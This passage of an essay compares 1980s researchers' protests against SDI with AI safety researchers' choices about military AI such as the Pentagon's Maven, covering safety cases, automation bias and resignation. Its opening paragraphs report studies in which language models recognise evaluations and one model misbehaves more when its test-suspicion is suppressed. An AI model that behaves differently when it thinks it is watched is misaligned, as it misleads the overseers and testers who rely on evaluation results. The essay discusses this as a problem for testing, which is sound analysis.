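In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave AI models transcripts of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked for the probability that each was a test. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave a randomly chosen test a higher probability than a randomly chosen real case 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and the human comparison group scored 92.

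Developers have reported the same thing. In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes the model's tests and known faults, Anthropic wrote that the model remarked on being tested in about 13 per cent of conversations with an automated auditor. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of this suspicion, it misbehaved more in some cases. A good result on such a test may therefore partly reflect the model's suspicion. Researchers also can't easily tell how often a model suspects a test without mentioning it.

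This affects only part of Maven. The computer-vision programs that draw boxes around vehicles in satellite images almost certainly can't recognize that they are being tested. The language models that answer officers' questions and suggest plans might. A tester could hide the difference between a test and real use by replaying real requests from past operations, but the military has those requests and outside researchers do not. That is another reason for safety researchers to ask what a grant will let them see.

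One response to weak tests is to make developers write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes several arguments a developer could make, including that the system is incapable of serious harm, that controls around it would prevent such harm, or that it will behave well even though it could do harm. A weapon system cannot pass as harmless, so its developer would have to rely on the other two. If the evidence for good behaviour came from tests that the model might recognise, the case would depend mostly on the officers who check its suggestions, and a reviewer could then ask how long each officer had to check them. In his essays, Parnas did much the same for SDI by setting out what people would have to know before they could trust it.

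### What Parnas has written about AI since

Parnas has continued to criticize AI, and his later work bears directly on systems like Maven. In *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Parnas, 2017), he accepted rules of thumb in programs only for choosing between acceptable answers or for speeding up a search that would still find the answer if there was one. He thought any other use of them made software untrustworthy, and he counted machine learning as a rule of thumb.

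Maven uses AI to decide which images people see first. One company's satellites alone collected so much in 2022 that an analyst would have needed 85 years to review a single day's images, its technology chief told CSIS. People will never look at most of what the AI passes over, so if it misses a sign of civilians, that sign may stay missed. The Pentagon also reportedly uses AI to recommend targets in Iran and to judge whether striking them is legal, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. By Parnas's rule, none of these uses is safe unless a person checks the AI's answer independently.

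Parnas also warned in *My Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2018), slides for a talk in Montreal, that programs which "almost always work" can be the most dangerous, because people come to depend on them. An officer who has approved 99 correct suggestions in a row will find it hard to check the next one as carefully. Researchers call this automation bias, and Klare quotes an analyst who fears that human approval could become "a mere formality". If one suggestion in 100 were wrong and officers approved them all, 13,000 targets would include 130 mistakes. Minab is uncertain evidence of automation bias. The preliminary military assessment that Klare describes found that the school had ended up on an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision, but officials told the New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than the new technology.

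Parnas's standard of trust has changed, though he may not see it that way. In 1985 he said that people come to trust software through long use and repair. In 2017 he wrote, "We cannot trust a device unless we know how it works." Maven may one day pass the earlier test and still fail the later one, because nobody can fully explain how a large neural network reaches an answer. The earlier test seems better, since doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and most drivers could not explain their brakes. But past use is a good guide only while conditions stay similar, and in war the enemy deliberately changes them. Knowing how a device works helps an engineer judge what will happen then. Parnas described a student's machine from the 1960s that won a coin-matching game by remembering its opponents' patterns, but anyone who knew how it worked could beat it.

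Some of his other claims have aged badly. In 2017 he wrote that computers had not solved character recognition and that neural networks could perform only "simple tasks". Large neural networks now write much of the software at many technology companies. Parnas (2025), *Regulation of AI and Other Untrustworthy Software*, the abstract of a conference speech, still says that AI software "always will be" untrustworthy, but it makes the more moderate proposal that governments require certain properties of all critical software, whether or not anyone calls it AI. *Does current AI represent a dead end?*, from BCS, the British professional body for computing, raises a similar concern about engineering, arguing that recent developments in AI have made responsible engineering harder.

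### How far the analogy goes

An American professor who refused SDI money was refusing the only organisation that wanted a shield against Soviet missiles. By contrast, many governments now buy AI for war. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, says that AI has become integral to targeting in the militaries of China, Russia, Ukraine, Britain and the United States. A boycott in one country would leave the rest free to carry on. Even within the United States, SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply the classified networks where Claude had been the first leading model. Michael promised that the Pentagon would never again depend on one model, so Anthropic's refusal has probably made the next company's refusal less effective.

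The large number of buyers also strengthens the argument Hassabis gave when Google dropped its limits on weapons. The organisers of the SDI pledge could say that the United States would lose no advantage to the Soviet Union by giving up a shield that wouldn't work. AI targeting does work, at least well enough for several armies to want it, and a country that gave it up might be at a disadvantage. A safety researcher can accept this and still want the systems tested, since hitting the wrong buildings is a disadvantage too.

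Most of the people who signed the SDI pledge worked in universities. Many AI safety researchers, like the laboratory scientists who wrote to Congress instead, work for employers who choose the customers. They can ask for other work, argue with their managers or leave. One OpenAI researcher argued his case publicly in Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a blog post about his company's Pentagon deal. He would have preferred OpenAI to concentrate on science, healthcare and education, and if someone had to work on weapons or spying, he wanted it to be another company. He made clear that he was speaking for himself. A professor with the same preference in 1985 could have signed the pledge.

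SDI was never built, so its critics had to argue from predictions. Maven is in use, and the Pentagon has made it a permanent programme, requesting $2.3 billion for it and a related system in the 2027 budget. Maven's critics could therefore get evidence that Parnas never had, such as how many strikes hit the wrong place, how long officers spent on each target and how often they rejected the system's suggestion. The Pentagon holds most of these figures, and outsiders can do little to check them. Unlike a claim that AI can never be trusted, a demand for their release would give Congress something specific to vote on.

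AI has repeatedly done things that sceptics said it could not, so safety researchers should word their criticism differently. Parnas said in 1985 that twenty more years of research would not produce a trustworthy shield, and he was probably right, but an AI critic who says that a model cannot do something may be wrong within a year. Promoters are often wrong too. In the 1980s Jacky reported "wide-eyed claims" for military AI that came to nothing at the time. It is safer to criticise the lack of evidence. "Nobody has shown that this system can tell a school from a barracks when the map is out of date" stays true until somebody shows it, and the developer can see from it what needs to be shown. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons on grounds of reliability was sensible, but it would have been more useful if the company had also said what result would change its mind.

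### Refusing, criticising and resigning

The protesters of the 1980s did three different things, and each has its own costs and ways of going wrong.

| Act | What it costs | What it needs in order to work | How it can backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing money | Nothing for some people, a laboratory for others | Few substitutes, or a visible sacrifice | Less careful people do the work, and critics lose access |
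| Publishing a technical critique | Months of work, and perhaps the funder's goodwill | An argument others can check, and an audience with power | The developer fixes the named faults and claims the system is safe |
| Resigning in public | A job or post, and inside knowledge from then on | A specific reason, and someone the public will believe | A more willing successor takes over, and critics call it politics |

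Refusal won an assurance from KAIST, but it is hard to use well against a buyer with many suppliers, such as the Pentagon. There are fewer AI safety researchers than there were physicists in 1985, so their refusal might matter more, but DARPA can hire general engineers to do much of the testing. Those engineers would probably do it less well, which would hurt the people near the targets more than it would hurt DARPA. Refusal makes more sense when a project needs a particular group's expertise or reputation, or when taking part would require lying. Researchers can also refuse as a matter of conscience, even if it achieves nothing.

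Of the three, a critique requires the least sacrifice from most people and lasts longest. Readers still argue about Parnas's essays, while the pledge had mostly faded by 1988. But a critic who lists faults also shows the developer what to repair. The Eastport group answered some of Parnas's objections by proposing a simpler design, and a safety researcher should be pleased if her critique has the same effect, provided that the repairs are real. The risk is that officials fix only the faults she found and tell Congress that the system has passed an independent review. She can reduce this risk by saying how she looked for faults and which parts she did not examine.

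Parnas's resignation drew attention partly because his reasons were technical. Some thirty years later, a post in Communications of the ACM still recalled that he had left because of what he knew as a scientist and had no political objection to SDI. People who have recently resigned from AI companies have rarely given arguments that outsiders could test. Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* also asks Google to stop working with the Department of Homeland Security because of its immigration raids. That request may be right, but it gives readers who agree with Turner about weapons but not about immigration a reason to discount the whole account.

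A researcher who refuses funding from the start never learns what insiders know. If she joins and later resigns, she can do so only once, so it helps to have her argument ready by then. Parnas sent his essays with his resignation letter, which drew attention to them. A researcher who takes a SABER grant could do the same, but only if her contract lets her publish after she leaves.
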